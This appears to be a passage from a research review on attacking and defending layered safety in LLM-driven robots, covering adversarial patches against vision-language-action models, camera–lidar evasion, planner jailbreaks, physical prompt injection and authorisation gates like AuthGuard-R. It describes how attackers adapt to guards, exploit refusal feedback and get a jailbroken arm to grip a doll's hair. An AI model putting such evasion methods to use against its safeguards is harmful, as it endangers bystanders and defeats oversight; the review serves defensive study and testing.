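| Study | Access to the target | Simulated tasks that failed, without and with the attack | Real-robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Encoders only | OpenVLA: 25% and 100%; OpenVLA-OFT: 3% and 65%; π0: 15% and 46% | None |
| Lu and colleagues | None; patch developed on OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four task groups: 2% and 94%; π0: 8% and 14% | Three tasks, three runs each; every run failed |
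| Wang and colleagues | Grey-box | OpenVLA: 81% with the attack | Failures rose from 28% to 88% on one task and from 42% to 92% on another |
| Han and colleagues | Predicted actions only | OpenVLA: 24% and 86%; π0-FAST: 15% and 100% | Demonstration on one task |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs only | π0 and RDT: 31 to 40 percentage points more failures | Five tasks; failures rose from 57% to 82% for RDT and from 40% to 72% for π0 |

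OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA with further training, and π0-FAST is a relative of π0.

These failure rates include failures that the attack's design did not cause. Xu and colleagues found that a patch of random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 25% to 47%. In Han and colleagues' tests, an ordinary picture of the same size raised it from 24% to 40%. Any unfamiliar object in view can make this model fail, so the fair measure of an attack is how much more often the model fails with it than with a harmless patch. Yang and colleagues compared their ball with a workspace that had no ball, so a plain ball might have caused part of the effect they report.

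Wang and colleagues ran the largest physical test of a flat patch, with 50 trials of each task with the patch and 50 without. Successes fell from 36 to 6 for putting a bottle in a pot, and from 29 to 4 for moving a toy between two bowls. They didn't compare the patch with an ordinary poster either, but these drops are much larger than those caused by harmless pictures in the simulators.

The results that Lu and colleagues and Han and colleagues label "physical" come from simulator tests of patches developed on images of real robots. In these tests, Lu and colleagues' patch made OpenVLA-OFT fail 60% of the time, compared with 94% for the patch developed on simulated images. Both papers also include trials on real robots, but these are small demonstrations.

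### Failing a task and carrying out a chosen action

The attacks by Xu, Lu, Wang and Yang and their colleagues all aim to make the robot fail its task. The arm misses the bottle or veers off course, but the attacker does not choose where it goes. An arm that misses or veers can still hurt somebody, but the scores reported for these attacks do not measure injuries or dangerous movements.

Han and colleagues tried to make the robot carry out an action chosen by the attacker, such as staying still or moving forward. Their main success rate counts every failed task, even if the robot didn't take the chosen action. They measured control separately, as the share of steps on which the robot took that action. Without a patch, OpenVLA took it by chance on 25% of steps. With a patch, the share was 82% when the attacker had full access and 67% when the attacker saw only predicted actions. In the second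 case, it ranged from 48% to 84% across the groups of tasks.

The printed patch stopped a real arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm resumed when the experimenters removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back, which is good evidence that the patch caused the stop. But Han and colleagues report no success rate over repeated physical trials.

Neither kind of attack shows by itself that a patch can get past a plan checker, because these robots produced no plan to check. A forced movement forward is more worrying than a frozen arm, but a controller that measures distance and contact force could still stop it. An attack on the warehouse robot would instead have to remove one particular person from the map while leaving the robot able to complete its delivery, which a patch that disrupts everything the robot does would fail to do.

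### Does a second vision model help?

A designer might give the plan checker its own vision model, hoping that a patch tuned to one model will not fool the other. The transfer results support this hope only when the models are quite different. Lu and colleagues' patch for OpenVLA raised the failure rate of OpenVLA-OFT from 3% to 57%, even when a separate version of OpenVLA-OFT was trained for each group of tasks. The patch raised π0's failure rate by only six points. Random noise raised π0's failure rate by about five points in Xu and colleagues' tests, so the transferred patch may have done little more than any strange object would.

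Han and colleagues tried the same method on π0-FAST and got a similar result. The model failed 26% of its tasks with the transferred patch, 21% with an ordinary picture and 15% with nothing added.

OpenVLA-OFT probably inherits its weakness from OpenVLA, whose image encoder it starts from. Xu and colleagues suspect that this encoder relies too heavily on the look of robot arms, which fill much of every picture in OpenVLA's training data. By contrast, π0 saw images from cameras on the robot's wrist from the start of its training. Lu and colleagues compared the internal features of their source model with those of a target and found that a single linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one from the other. Models with different names can therefore have much in common, and a checker built on a relative of the planner's vision model would share some of that model's weaknesses.

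Using a quite different model doesn't protect a robot from an attacker who can practise on that model. π0-FAST failed 26% of its tasks under a static attack, which used the patch transferred from another model, but 100% under an adaptive attack, for which Han and colleagues developed a patch from π0-FAST's own outputs. A maker who tested only with transferred patches would have concluded that π0-FAST was fairly robust.

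The adaptive attack took more effort. Han and colleagues used about 205,000 queries by default to develop one patch. In a separate test of different query budgets, the failure rate was 49% with about 13,000 queries and 100% with the full budget. Yang and colleagues' optimisation ran for about a week on one graphics processor, while Wang and colleagues' attacker, who had access to the model's internals, needed less than a minute. A limit on queries would slow an attacker who develops the patch on a deployed robot, but not one who uses their own copy of an open-source model.

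The attacker must still fool both vision models with the same object. Yang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They developed one texture against π0 and RDT in alternation, and it lowered the success of both. But they tested the models one at a time, and the texture only had to make each model fail its task. In a robot with two vision models, the object would have to make both miss the same person at the same moment.

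### One object against a camera and a laser

Vehicle makers have long used different types of sensor for the same reason. Most self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances by timing laser pulses. If an attack leaves one sensor unaffected, some method of combining the sensors' data can in principle still find the obstacle.

On their own, earlier attacks gave engineers some reason to think that cameras and lidar fail separately. A sticker changes the colours in a camera image but not the shape that lidar measures. Lasers aimed at the lidar could create false readings, but nobody had shown that they would also fool the camera's vision model.

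In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a single object could go undetected by both sensors. They altered the shapes of everyday objects, including a traffic cone that ended up looking slightly worn or broken, until driving software no longer detected them. They attacked the perception systems of Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems, with full knowledge of how they combined camera and lidar data.

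| Test | What had to fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three object types, each added to 100 recorded driving scenes | Combined camera and lidar detection | Over 91% success |
| Printed object in front of a real vehicle | Lidar detection only | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Printed object in a miniature scene | Camera and lidar detection | Missed at 85–90% of 20 positions |
| Altered cone in a driving simulator | The vehicle's avoidance of a collision | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

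The simulated vehicle had no collisions with an ordinary cone, but one cone with an altered shape made both sensors fail together every time. Tests with ordinary cones could have continued for a long time without revealing this joint failure. The two sensors had looked independent because ordinary cones and the earlier attacks rarely disturb both.

The physical tests provide weaker evidence than the simulations. Cao and colleagues tested the camera and lidar together only in miniature, and 17 or 18 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 99%. The 108 lidar frames came from a moving vehicle and resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than 108 separate trials would. An object developed for one way of combining the sensors worked on another about 75% of the time, so full knowledge of the target helped but wasn't essential.

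The attack did not target the emergency brakes that some vehicles also have, which use radar or ultrasound. Cao and colleagues argue that these brakes are an unreliable backup, citing a test in which those on popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time. That is a reason not to rely on the brake alone, but a third sensor that prevents 40% of collisions is still much better than none.

The object that Cao and colleagues hid from both sensors was also the attacker's own, a cone that the attacker could reshape. Since an attacker can't reshape a warehouse worker, hiding a person from both sensors would require something the person wears or carries, or a nearby object that disrupts detection around it. That is a different problem, and probably a harder one.

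### Later work on combined sensors

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of road vehicles, published from 2019 to 2025. Most attack only one type of sensor, and only a few attack the step that combines data from several. In later work on combined sensors, one study used objects that interfered with camera, lidar and radar at once and got past the vehicle's redundancy checks. Another kept the false camera and lidar data consistent, which makes the deception harder to detect by comparing the two.

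Khan and colleagues also simulated their own attack, which combined an infrared laser with false lidar signals to make the vehicle detect an object that wasn't there. They did not test it on a road, and they say the field as a whole has too little real-world testing. Their review covers only road vehicles because many other robots have different and sometimes simpler sensors. Someone attacking a delivery robot with one camera and no lidar would not have to fool a camera and lidar at once, as Cao and colleagues set out to do.

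How the software combines its sensors determines which attacks are hard. If it records a person whenever either the camera or the lidar detects one, an attacker must fool both sensors to hide a real person but only one to create a false detection. If the software requires both sensors to agree, an attacker can hide a person by fooling just one, but must fool both to create a false detection. A robot that works near people should generally use the first rule, because a false detection usually causes only a stop or a detour. But ordinary sensor errors also cause false stops, and a maker who wants fewer of them will be tempted to use the second rule.

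### Distance, viewpoint and time in view

Several things can weaken a patch that has to work through a real camera, including how little of the image it fills. In Han and colleagues' simulations with full access to OpenVLA, patches that filled 1% of the image or less had a modest effect. The failure rate was 77% when the patch filled 2% of the image and 99% when it filled 5%. A sheet of paper's area in the image falls with the square of its distance from the camera, so a sheet that fills 5% at one metre fills 1.25% at two metres. An attacker can fairly easily make a patch large enough for a workbench under a fixed camera. Across a warehouse, the patch would have to be closer to the size of a billboard, although a moving robot may eventually come near enough for a smaller one to work.

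An object's effect also depends on viewpoint. Wang and colleagues mounted their printed patch on a rigid support that faced the camera, so their results are little evidence of how well a creased sheet at an angle would work. Yang and colleagues' ball looks similar from many directions, but its effect depended on how many of the robot's three cameras had it in view. It cut success by 31 to 40 points when all three did and by 14 to 19 points when only one did. More cameras can therefore protect a robot if some of them don't have the object in view, but they don't weaken the effect of a ball in plain view of them all.

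Xu and colleagues likewise found that models with two cameras failed less often than OpenVLA, which has one. They put a separate patch in each camera's image because they could not work out how one patch would appear to both. This gave the attacker an advantage over someone using a single printed sheet. The models also differ in other ways, so the extra camera may not fully explain the result.

The ball still worked when Yang and colleagues added random lighting and irrelevant objects to their simulated scenes. Both models completed only about 2% of their tasks with the ball present, although the lighting and objects alone had already reduced their success to about a third. On the real robot, which added printing and camera errors, the ball kept just over 80% of the effect it had in simulation on the same tasks. Lu and colleagues expect flat patches to lose more of their effect on real robots,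 because blur and clutter disturb the pattern and because the smoothing of a real arm's movements can absorb some wrong commands.

Motion gives a world model some protection that a vision-language-action model may lack. Suppose a patch has a 90% chance of hiding the crouching worker from the vision model in each frame, independently of the other frames, and the map keeps anyone detected even once. After 30 frames, the probability that the worker is still missing from the map is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A vision-language-action model that responds only to the latest image would be misled in about 90% of frames.

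Consecutive frames are not independent, though, because a pattern that works from one angle will probably work from almost the same angle a moment later. Tracking software also often waits for several detections in a row before it adds an object to the map, to filter out brief false detections. If it waited for three, a patch that failed only in isolated frames would still keep the worker off the map. Requiring fewer detections for people would make the robot harder to deceive but cause more false stops.

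### What the tested defences recover

Some researchers have tried compressing, blurring or adding noise to the image before the model receives it, which can destroy the fine detail that some attacks depend on. These defences did little against these patches. Wang and colleagues' attack made 81% of tasks fail without a defence, 79% with compression and 80% with blur. Under the heaviest compression that Han and colleagues tried, OpenVLA still failed 90% of the time and π0-FAST 100%.

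Xu and colleagues got better results by retraining OpenVLA's image encoder. They exposed it to many patches and trained it to give nearly the same output as it would without them. These are the average failure rates over the four groups of tasks:

| What was in the scene | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25% | 27% |
| Random noise | 47% | 27% |
| Xu and colleagues' patch | 100% | 66% |
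| An earlier patch aimed at the arm's position | 97% | 61% |
| An earlier patch aimed at the size of its movements | 97% | 78% |

Random noise had almost no effect on the retrained encoder, and retraining reduced performance very little when there was no patch. It restored much less of the performance lost to patches made to cause failure. On the longest tasks, which give errors more time to build up, Xu and colleagues' patch still caused failure 91% of the time. Retraining also helped against two kinds of patch that it had not used, which suggests the encoder learned something more general than how to recognise one pattern.

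An attacker can also develop new patches against the retrained encoder, as Han and colleagues did against π0-FAST. Retraining one encoder protects only the components that depend on it. It would not stop a planner from relying on a false sign or help the lidar detect an obstacle whose shape hides it.

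## Has any attack defeated all the layers together?

As of November 2026, no published experiment appears to have defeated all the safety layers on a working robot in one attempt, although researchers had got past each kind of layer in at least one experiment.

### What would count

An experiment would have to meet four conditions:

1. The robot runs a separate input filter, a plan checker, and perception that builds the world model from the robot's own sensors.
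2. One attack gets past all of them in the same attempt.
3. The robot carries out a harmful movement.
4. The attacker has only the access that a user, a visitor or a careful reader of the product's documentation would have.

An attack gets past perception if the resulting world model contains nothing that would make another layer stop the robot, either because the model is wrong or because it omits a relevant detail. Harm to a stand-in such as a doll counts, since no laboratory should aim a robot at a person.

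The attack doesn't have to be adaptive, although a failed attack says more about the defence if it was.

### How the published attacks score

Most of the attacks so far work through words, printed patterns or altered shapes. The attack in *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) only rearranges ordinary objects. A robot told to clear a desk can safely remove an item in one layout, but in another the same item supports something heavy, which falls when the robot removes the item.

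| Study | Layers present | Layers attacked | Adaptation to the defence | Physical execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | Planner's refusals; obstacle avoidance on the Go2 | Both, in separate attacks | Yes, to the planner or a copy of it | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Planner's refusals | Refusals | No, fixed designs | Yes, on two arms |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Refusals, plan checker | Both | Yes, but only in simulation | RoboGuard stopped all 35 static attacks |
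| Taheri and colleagues, on SafePlan | Input filter, refusals, plan checker | All three | Yes, with every layer's verdict visible | No |
| Huang and colleagues, with Blindfold | Safety check in the prompt, refusals, motion limits | Check and refusals | No, one attempt prepared in advance | Yes, 12 of 20 |
| Chepuri and Srivastava | Refusals, safety gate, authorisation gate | All three | Yes | No |
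| Cao and colleagues | Camera and lidar detection | Both | Yes, with full knowledge | Real objects, but collisions only in simulation |
| Han and colleagues | None around the vision-language-action model | The model | Yes | The arm stopped, on one task |
| Liu and colleagues | A guard added to a vision-language-action model | The model; the guard faced the same layouts | No | Yes |

None of these robots had all three of a separate input filter, a plan checker and working perception, so no attack on them, however good, could have met the conditions. The lack of a demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a full set of layers would stop an attack. Companies may also have tested attacks on a full set without publishing the results.

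### Past the filter and the plan checker

Taheri and colleagues' test of SafePlan includes the attack that comes closest, judged by the number of layers defeated. SafePlan screens the instruction, writes conditions that the plan must meet, generates the plan, and checks it against those conditions. An attack counted as a success only if the harm was still in the final plan, so each of the adaptive attacker's six successes got past the input filter, the planner and the plan checker in the same attempt.

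The request to move a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet, which also got past RoboGuard, shows that a single mistake can be enough to defeat all the layers. SafePlan's three screening steps accepted the request as part of a routine audit. The later steps adopted the move as the goal, and the final check compared the plan with conditions that did not require the detector to keep working. The plan checker added almost no protection because it depended on what the filter had already accepted.

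In this test, the planner read a text description of the scene and no robot moved. The attacker also received the verdict and reasoning of every screening step, which a real product would be unlikely to reveal.

### Harm on a real arm

Judged by physical harm, Blindfold comes closest to defeating all the layers. Huang and colleagues tried 20 malicious instructions, once each, on a robot arm with GPT-4o as its planner. The attack got past the safeguards 18 times, and the arm carried out 12 of the instructions. In one, it closed its gripper on the hair of a toy that stood in for the user. With only 20 attempts, the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

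Two safeguards were running besides the planner's own training, but neither was a strong test of the attack. One was a prompt-based check for harmful instructions. It was probably not a separate filter, because Wang and colleagues class it in their guardrail benchmark with methods that add safety reminders or risk-checking steps to the planner's own prompt. The other was the arm's built-in safe mode, which limits speed, acceleration and joint angles, but a gripper can pinch somebody slowly without exceeding any of these limits. *Not an Accident* (2026) describes SIREN, a tool that targets this layer more directly by searching for attacks on the safety filters in humanoid robots' controllers.

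Huang and colleagues also gave the planner the objects' coordinates so that perception errors would not dominate the results. This is reasonable for an experiment on planners, but it removes perception, one of the layers that a joint attack has to pass.

### A dangerous room and an honest instruction

Liu and colleagues' attacker has the most realistic access, because anyone who can enter a room can move things in it. An input filter would have nothing to reject, and the cameras record the scene accurately. In simulation, five robot policies caused the hazard in 79% to 93% of the dangerous layouts. When the same objects stood in equally unusual but harmless positions, the rate was at most 1.4%, so the unusual layout alone does not explain the hazards.

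The study also tested a guard, a vision-language model trained to predict the effects of each proposed action and block hazardous ones. The guard lowered the average rate from 83% to 7% in simulation and cut the rate by about 63 percentage points on real robots. It did nearly as well on kinds of trap missing from its training data.

But nobody chose those layouts to fool the guard. Even an unskilled attacker could keep rearranging the room, and if each new layout had an independent 7% chance of success, the attacker would need about 14 on average. An attacker who learns from each failure might need fewer. The attacker could also need many more if the guard's misses are concentrated in a few kinds of layout that this attacker can't create.

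### Why the parts do not add up to a whole

Researchers have shown a joint attack only in parts. The survey *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects such parts into chains in which false sensor data corrupts the robot's world state, the planner acts on that state, and the motors carry out the plan. It describes a robot operating on "a coherent but false state", whose actions pass its own checks but are still dangerous. However, the evidence for the links often comes from different studies on different machines, and an attack that works on one link may fail at the next.

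Separate tests of even two layers leave a wide range of possible results for the pair. Wang and colleagues ran six guardrails one at a time in a household simulator. Against RoboPAIR, Llama Guard 3 Vision let 14.8% of attacks through when it read only the instruction, and EMBGuard let 34.6% through when it read only the plan. A robot with both might let through anything from 0%, if the two never missed the same attack, to 14.8%, if EMBGuard missed everything that Llama Guard missed. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 5.1%, but the separate results don't show whether that is too high or too low. RoboPAIR also tuned its prompts against the planner, not either guardrail, so an attack adapted to them might do better.

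Showing that a joint attack is possible in principle takes much less evidence. An object that hid the crouching warehouse worker from the cameras' vision model would be enough, even with every other layer working as designed, as long as no laser or contact sensor stopped the robot in time.

An attacker may be able to beat each of a robot's safety layers on its own and still have no attack that beats them all together, because some layer may always catch what the others miss.

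### Reasons to expect a joint attack to be easier on a robot

The nearest evidence comes from chatbots. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested filters that had held one attack to a 0% success rate. When the attack was adapted to the pipeline, it succeeded 71% of the time, or 33% without access to the target.

Robots may do worse than this because their layers often rely on the same world model as well as the same text. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists protection against shared errors in state estimation as an open challenge.

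An attacker can also reach the planner through inputs that the input filter does not check. *RIPA* (2026) tests signs and falsified sensor data. In one case, the false data showed nearby obstacles in seven of eight directions while the way ahead was clear, and the planner treated the robot as boxed in. That attack only keeps the robot from moving, but a plan checker that relied on the same data would have had no basis for rejecting the planner's conclusion.

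Layers often share a language model as well. Taheri and colleagues ran every component on the same model in each test. This made the comparison between defences fair, but the tests don't show whether mixing two models would have stopped more attacks. Layers can also share rules. *LEASH* (2026) combines several safety gates with one safety policy, which keeps the gates consistent but could leave them all without a rule for the same hazard.

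A new layer can also give attackers something new to exploit. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attacking and defending programs took turns revising themselves against each other in simulated driving and humanoid tasks. By the fifth and sixth generations, the attackers had begun to target the new defence itself. In one match, an attacker deliberately triggered the defence's stand-down, and the match ended in a collision. These attackers had more access than a visitor would, because they could send messages inside the robot's software.

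### Reasons to expect it to be harder

Each layer adds a condition that the same attack has to meet, and these conditions may conflict. Blindfold provides some evidence that the conflict is small. With GPT-4o in simulation, disguising the intent raised the share of attacks that got past the safeguards from 60% to 93%. Among those that got past, the share that achieved their aim fell only from 80% to 78%. But those safeguards mainly checked language. In Taheri and colleagues' adaptive test, no attack got past RuleGraph, which requires an attack to satisfy several different checks.

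To cause harm, an attack must get past the safety checks and also produce a plan that works. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, EMBGuard let 66% of attacks through when it read the plan together with the camera image, but only 31% of attacks ended in the intended hazard. The others that got through failed for reasons such as a clumsy plan.

An attack that succeeds against the planner may leave signs that another layer could use to detect it. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) placed readable text in a robot's workspace and ran 5,670 trials on three planners. The attacks succeeded in 27% of trials with GPT-4o, 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% with Qwen3-VL-32B. In 99.9% of the successes, the planner's written reasoning acknowledged the text. A checker that read this reasoning might flag the attack, but it would also be reading the attacker's words.

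Physical attempts are slow, and other people can see them. At one attempt a minute, the queries that Han and colleagues used to develop one patch would take a real robot 142 days without a break. Automating the search is also hard, because something has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best of 13 automated judges reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 at telling whether a robot had completed a manipulation task. An attacker watching in person could judge better, but would have to be there for every failed attempt.

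Finally, an attacker who sees the robot stay still can't tell which layer stopped it. McKenzie and colleagues' 71% result assumed that the attacker could see which component had blocked a request. Chepuri and Srivastava don't tell their black-box attacker which part of the mission policy an action broke. Without such feedback, the attacker can't defeat the layers one at a time. But hiding the feedback isn't a complete defence, since the attack behind the 33% result was developed without querying the target.

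An attacker who can practise on a copy of the target is hindered much less by slow attempts, witnesses and missing feedback. Robey and colleagues did this with the Go2's planner, and Huang and colleagues prepared Blindfold's attacks on a small open model. Copying a whole robot is harder, because the copy needs the same plan checker, the same vision model and something close to the same room. Huang and colleagues found that their attack worked less well when its commands did not match the robot's viewpoint, which the attacker could not see. A hospital visitor would have to guess most of these details, but a malicious owner has the robot, the room and as much time as they like, and could rehearse the complete attack in private before using it on anyone.

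## Which designs and tests reduce the risk of joint failure?

A joint attack is easier when several layers read the same input, when one layer can switch off another, when the robot reveals which layer refused, and when failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. Designers can address all four conditions. According to GRASP Lab, Pappas, Robey and their co-authors recommend explicit safety rules in the model's standing instructions, training data that covers safety, and checkpoints at several stages of the system. The rules and the training act on the same language model, so one jailbreak may defeat both. Checkpoints can protect the robot better if they don't all depend on that model or on the same inputs.

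### Giving the layers different inputs

Withholding the attacker's words from a safety layer, as RoboGuard and RuleGraph do, protects the layer from being manipulated by them, but the layer then has to anticipate more hazards on its own.

Taheri and colleagues also tested whether dividing the checking helps. RuleGraph normally drafts and checks a plan for each safety rule separately, then merges the plans and checks again after every merge. When a single loop handled all the rules at once, 2 of the 97 household instructions led to harm, compared with none under the normal design, and the number handled correctly fell from 81 to 65. The difference in harm could easily be due to chance, but the drop in correctly handled instructions is too large for that. However, separate checks take more model calls, and in this test they all used the same model and the same description of the scene. An attacker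 who falsified that description could still mislead all of them.

A low-level controller can use its own rangefinder or force sensor, which text and flat patterns barely affect. A fixed limit on speed or force does not depend on any description of the scene. However, extra sensors cost money, and a limit low enough to protect the frailest person nearby makes the robot slow or weak everywhere. An attacker can still try an object whose shape causes errors in both camera and laser readings, or choose a harm that stays within the limits, such as delivering the wrong medicine.

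### A mission that camera text cannot change

AuthGuard-R, which Chepuri and Srivastava described in September 2026, gives one layer, the gate, an input that neither the planner nor the cameras can alter. A program first turns the operator's request into a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, any numerical limits, and a deadline. A language model may suggest the entries, but the operator must review the result and sign it cryptographically. The gate then uses only the signed mission, not the original request.

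The gate compares every action the planner proposes with the list. It is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always gets the same answer:

authorised(a) = C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ … ∧ Cₘ(a)

Each C is a yes-or-no check, such as whether the destination is on the list or the mission is still valid. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot moves only if the action passes every C and the safety gate.

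AuthGuard-R labels every value with its source and does not let camera text change a destination. In the hospital example, the gate therefore rejects the trip to Station 103, and the robot can stop or ask the operator. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new version of the mission, and the gate then accepts the trip to Station 103.

Someone therefore has to be available to sign changes. An operator who gets tired of signing them may start writing broad missions, such as delivery to any nurse station, under which the false notice would work.

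Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an action outside the signed mission has a negligible chance of getting through if the cryptography is secure and the gate checks the list correctly. The proof holds even if the attacker completely controls the planner, so a more persuasive jailbreak would not improve the attacker's chances.

### The MissionPAIR trials

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate with two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B. In each trial, the planner received a legitimate task and a false observation from an untrusted source, such as text read by a camera or a transcript of speech. The trials covered six categories of attack, with ten repeats each. Most were attempts to change one part of the mission, such as the goal, the object or the permitted area.

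The fixed attack used a template that became more insistent over up to three rounds. In the adaptive attack, called MissionPAIR, a second copy of the planner's model read the planner's last reply and revised the false observation.

| Planner | Attack | Planner followed the false observation | Gate rejected the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
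| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

In the 240 trials, the gate rejected all 109 unauthorised results, whether the planner in front of it often resisted the attacks or usually failed to. This is a good reason to keep authorisation out of the planner.

However, the 109 rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. A fixed program has to reject any destination missing from its list, so repeating one attack ten times is close to running the same test ten times. One category of attack, trying to activate a capability that the mission doesn't grant, never worked on either planner in 40 trials, so the gate was tested against it only in a hand-written case. MissionPAIR also adapted to the planner's replies, so these trials provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts to the gate. It did worse than the template against Qwen, perhaps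 because such a small model was also writing the attacks.

In the most informative case, from an early run, the planner proposed returning to base, which the robot was supposed to do only when its battery was low. The signed mission left out that condition, so the gate accepted the action. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. The gate worked correctly both times, and the error was in the mission it enforced, as it was in RoboGuard's constraints.

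The trials used neither a simulator nor a robot. In a separate test, the gate accepted all seven harmless actions, but seven are too few to show that it rarely blocks legitimate work.

The guarantees still don't cover wrong state estimates or malicious operators who have a valid key. For example, if a robot mistook Station 103 for Station 101, the gate would let it hand over the medicine in the wrong place. A bug in the program that translates the planner's output could also cause the gate to approve a forbidden command by making it look like a permitted one.

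The gate also does not help when the robot could cause harm while carrying out the operator's intended mission. In the warehouse example, the operator wants a pallet in the storeroom, so the gate would approve the trip even though the crouching worker is missing from the map.

### Removing authority over other layers

The simplest way to keep the planner from switching off another layer, as the Go2's planner could, is to remove the functions that do this from the list it can call. AuthGuard-R also prevents the planner from widening its own mission or sending commands straight to the motors.

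Some jobs require exceptions, such as entering a restricted room. AuthGuard-R gives each action a risk score and requires more approvals as the score rises. Ordinary navigation needs one person's approval, entry to a restricted area may need two people's, and disabling a safety interlock may need approval from a set number of supervisors in a larger group. Each approval should cover only one particular action in one version of the mission, so that permission to enter one room does not allow entry to others.

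Extra supervisors cause delays, and they add less protection than their number suggests if they all rely on the same information. Suppose each of three supervisors wrongly approves 10% of dangerous requests. If they judge independently, all three approve one dangerous request in a thousand. But if they all read the same misleading summary, written by a jailbroken planner, and either all accept it or all reject it, the rate stays at 10%.

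Designers must also decide what happens when the gate fails. If a crash lets the planner's raw commands reach the motors, an attacker has a reason to cause one. After a failure, AuthGuard-R instead blocks ordinary actions and allows only a short list of emergency ones, such as stopping or releasing a dangerous grip. An attacker who can crash or flood the gate then cannot redirect the medicine but can prevent its delivery, which may also harm a patient. Stopping can also be unsafe, since a stationary robot can block an emergency exit.

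### Hiding which layer refused

An attacker who learns which layer refused can work on the layers one at a time, which takes far fewer tries than beating them all at once. AuthGuard-R's gate gives a reason code for each rejection, such as an object being outside the mission. A robot could keep these codes in a protected log and give the user the same plain refusal every time.

Withholding the reason for a refusal makes honest mistakes harder to correct. An operator who has mistyped a room number will not know whether to fix the number, charge the robot or call an engineer. Giving reason codes only to authenticated operators would help honest ones, but it would also help a malicious operator.

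The attacker may still be able to work out why an action was refused. AuthGuard-R is designed to check authorisation first and skip the safety analysis for any action that fails, so a quick refusal could reveal that it came from the authorisation check. Adding a delay would hide this but slow the robot down. The attacker can also learn from the robot's movements. If the robot sets off and stops at the storeroom door, the attacker knows that the input filter and the planner both accepted the order.

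There is little evidence on how much secrecy helps. When Taheri and colleagues showed the attacker the internal decisions of RoboGuard and SafePlan, both guards let more attacks through. But the attacker had also begun to develop prompts against the guarded robot, so the feedback may explain only part of the increase. Testing a second attacker who sees only the final verdict would separate the two effects. Chepuri and Srivastava propose comparing black-box, grey-box and white-box attackers, because a large gap between them may mean that the reason codes leak useful information. A white-box attacker already knows the codes, so a sound design shouldn't depend on hiding them.

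### Limiting attempts

White-box RoboPAIR got past RoboGuard 5.2% of the time. If separate attacks of this kind succeeded independently, the chance that at least one of k would work is

1 − (1 − 0.052)ᵏ

Three attacks would give the attacker a 15% chance of success, and thirteen would give about 50%. A robot that locked the user out after three refusals would keep the attacker's chance near 15%.

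A robot that locks after repeated refusals can lock during normal use, because it also refuses some legitimate tasks. If a hospital robot gets 60 legitimate requests a day and wrongly refuses 5% of them, it will average three refusals a day without any attacker. The designer can raise the refusal limit, which gives attackers more tries, or have a person review repeated refusals, which takes staff time. An attacker can also easily stop the robot by making bad requests until it locks everyone out.

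A limit on refusals is even less effective against attacks placed in the robot's surroundings. If the planner ignores a false notice, no layer records a refusal, so the attacker can keep trying new notices without reaching the limit. An attacker may also spread attempts over several accounts or robots, or practise on a copy. A limit is most useful when the attacker has to learn from one particular robot and every failed attempt on it leaves a record.

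### A test with every layer running

Testing these measures one by one would show whether each works as designed, but not whether the whole robot resists a joint attack. Testing the whole robot requires running everything together, from the input filter to the low-level controller, with a world model the robot builds from its own sensors. The testers should know the design, including the rules and the models. They should also be free to change the instruction and the scene in the same attempt, because a vague order and a rearranged room may do harm together when neither would alone. The tests can use dolls or other stand-ins for people.

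Testers should record every layer's verdict on every attempt. If the filter rejects an instruction, they can still run it through the later layers in simulation to see whether those would have caught it too. This measures how often the layers miss the same attack, so testers don't have to estimate it by multiplying separate miss rates.

Testers should report their budget in working hours, queries and physical trials, what they could see and change, and how the share of successful searches rises with effort. Suppose ten teams may each make up to 1,000 attempts, and four of them eventually find a joint attack. The success rate is about 0.05% per attempt but 40% per team. The rate per team is more useful to a hospital that expects a determined attacker, who needs to find only one attack and can then reuse it. Testers should also repeat each successful attack to see how reliable it is.

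Physical trials are slow, so testers will probably search for attacks mostly in simulation and try only the best ones on the robot. This could miss attacks that depend on real lighting or real sensor faults, so some of the budget should go to searching on the robot itself.

To check that the testers can find a weakness, the maker could also secretly remove one important rule from the plan checker for part of the test. If the testers don't get past the weakened checker either, their failure against the complete robot is only weak evidence that the robot is safe.

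The same test should count how many useful tasks the robot wrongly blocks, alters or leaves unfinished. Yeke and colleagues' paired goals are a good model, but each pair comes with a single still image, and a robot's surroundings change as it works. RuleGraph completed all 40 safe instructions that Taheri and colleagues gave it. Chepuri and Srivastava propose pairing every false change of mission with an identical change that the operator has signed, which would show whether a gate blocks the attack only by refusing all changes.

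### What zero successes prove

A test may well end with no successful attack. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For RoboGuard's 0 of 35 on the physical robot, this gives 0.082, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. (This is a one-sided bound. A two-sided interval, like the one given earlier for RoboPAIR's 35 successes, would reach 10%.)

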